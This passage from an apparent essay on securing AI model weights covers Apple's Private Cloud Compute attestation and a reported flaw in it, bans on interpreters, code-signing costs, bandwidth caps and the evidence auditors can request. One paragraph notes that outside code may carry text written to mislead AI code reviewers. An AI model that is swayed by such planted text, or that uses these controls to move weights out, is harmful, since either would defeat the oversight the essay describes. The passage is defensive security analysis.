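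Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build, and users' devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running published software. Outside researchers can search an image for Python, command shells, JavaScript engines and the small scripting languages that some libraries contain. If they found an interpreter, they would then need to check whether it accepts text from a user's request or from a file that can change. Few companies give outsiders comparable access to their software.

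A 2026 flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows what such a search could miss. *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27*, an article on the site of the software company SoftwareSeni, reports that a program that runs early in the server's startup could be made to write files with full privileges. The server's proof of its software covered the installed programs but not the configuration files that this program wrote. Apple fixed the flaw and paid a $150,000 reward. The equivalent mistake on a Python host would be to sign every script but not the settings file that selects among them.

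In 2026 Apple began running some requests on Google's servers with NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the original requirements, including the ban on privileged access and the publication of all binaries, but describes the protections as still being phased in during a summer preview. It doesn't mention interpreters. Whether they are allowed matters more on these servers than on Apple's own hardware, because so much of the AI software for NVIDIA chips uses Python.

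*OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a similar design for widely available hardware, criticises the original system because Apple both operates the servers and makes the chips used to verify them. The Google version partly addresses this by relying on at least two independent vendors to prove what software is running on components that could leak users' data, but Apple still decides which software its devices will trust.

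### What the rules cost researchers

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered very useful and inexpensive and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. These opinions date from 2024, before the Level 5 draft contained a concrete proposal.

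Signing would slow research if every experiment required it. A researcher who tries 30 small changes a day, each needing a 20-minute review, would create ten hours of reviewing a day. The procedure avoids most of this by letting exploratory code run unsigned on hosts without weights. If two of a week's changes are worth trying on the large model, reviewing both takes 40 minutes.

The strict rules would still hinder some research. An effect that appears only in the largest model can't be explored on a small one, and a researcher who has to request a new reviewed operation will test fewer ideas than one with a notebook. Training spread over several sites may also become impractical, because the Level 5 draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves and requires encrypted physical media for any transfer above the bandwidth limit. Thiergart and colleagues ask for creative solutions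 to this problem and don't claim to have one. A company could reasonably decide that protecting a model with modest capabilities doesn't justify these losses, and apply the strict rules only above a certain level of capability.

Signing may also become a formality. One reviewer with 200 requests a week has 12 minutes for each and will soon start approving whatever looks familiar. If 150 of those requests are experiments that could run elsewhere, moving them leaves 48 minutes for each of the rest. Managers can also test the reviewer by occasionally submitting a harmless change that breaks a rule. Automated signing, like Ansible's, needs extra care because it can approve code that nobody has read.

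An AI model can help search code for problems, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that outside code may contain text written to mislead AI reviewers. A person should therefore make the decision for code that will run beside the weights. If access is granted separately, a bad script that gets through a careless review still needs a custodian's permission to read anything.

Research hosts need their own security even though they hold no weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems, which are spread across source code, documents and experiments. It identifies 44 ways to attack these insights and proposes five levels of protection. A bandwidth cap does little to protect them, because a one-megabyte source file can be copied out in eight seconds at 1 megabit per second, and some insights fit into a short conversation.

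### Evidence to ask for

Internal and external reviewers shouldn't accept a policy document as proof that the rules work. In the 24H2 failure on Windows, the policy was correct but the script host didn't enforce it.

| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows which processes read weights | The inventory, compared with the logs of the storage system and key service | A process appears in the logs but not in the inventory |
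| Serving hosts have no interpreter | A search of the installed image, including shells and engines inside libraries | The search covered only files named "python" |
| Only signed code runs | Attempts to run a harmless unsigned script as a file, an import, command-line text and piped input | Somebody tested only the script file |
| Code approval doesn't confer access | A signed test script that runs without a grant and fails to read the weights | The same person can approve both |
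| Research hosts can't read weights | An attempt to open a weight file from a notebook, with a researcher's own account | Researchers share an account with the training system |
| The cap holds | A test transfer of dummy data from several hosts at once | The limit is a software setting on each host |

The tests should use harmless substitutes, such as a one-line script. To test the cap, the company can time how long a file of random numbers takes to leave, since random numbers compress even less than weights do. RAND's Level 4 includes automated and manual attempts to remove weights, and the Level 5 draft calls for regular exfiltration tests but lets each organisation choose how often to run them. The company should repeat the script tests after every update to the interpreter or the operating system.

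The reviewer should also ask for records that the company would rather not show, including the list of exceptions, with the reason and expiry date for each, and the proportion of signing requests that the company refused. A year without refusals suggests that nobody was reading the requests. The reviewer should check emergency accounts separately, since an engineer using one to repair a failed training run at night may be able to open a shell on a host that holds the weights.

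Outside evidence is more useful, provided that the reviewer checks its scope. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code on the servers with whatever privileges the attacker chooses. That gives outside researchers a reason to look for the failure that a ban on interpreters is meant to prevent. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) includes the accounting firm Ernst & Young's examination of management's claims about controls from May 2025 to April 2026. The examination covers the system that provisions the servers, so a reviewer couldn't use it to show that no interpreter runs on them.
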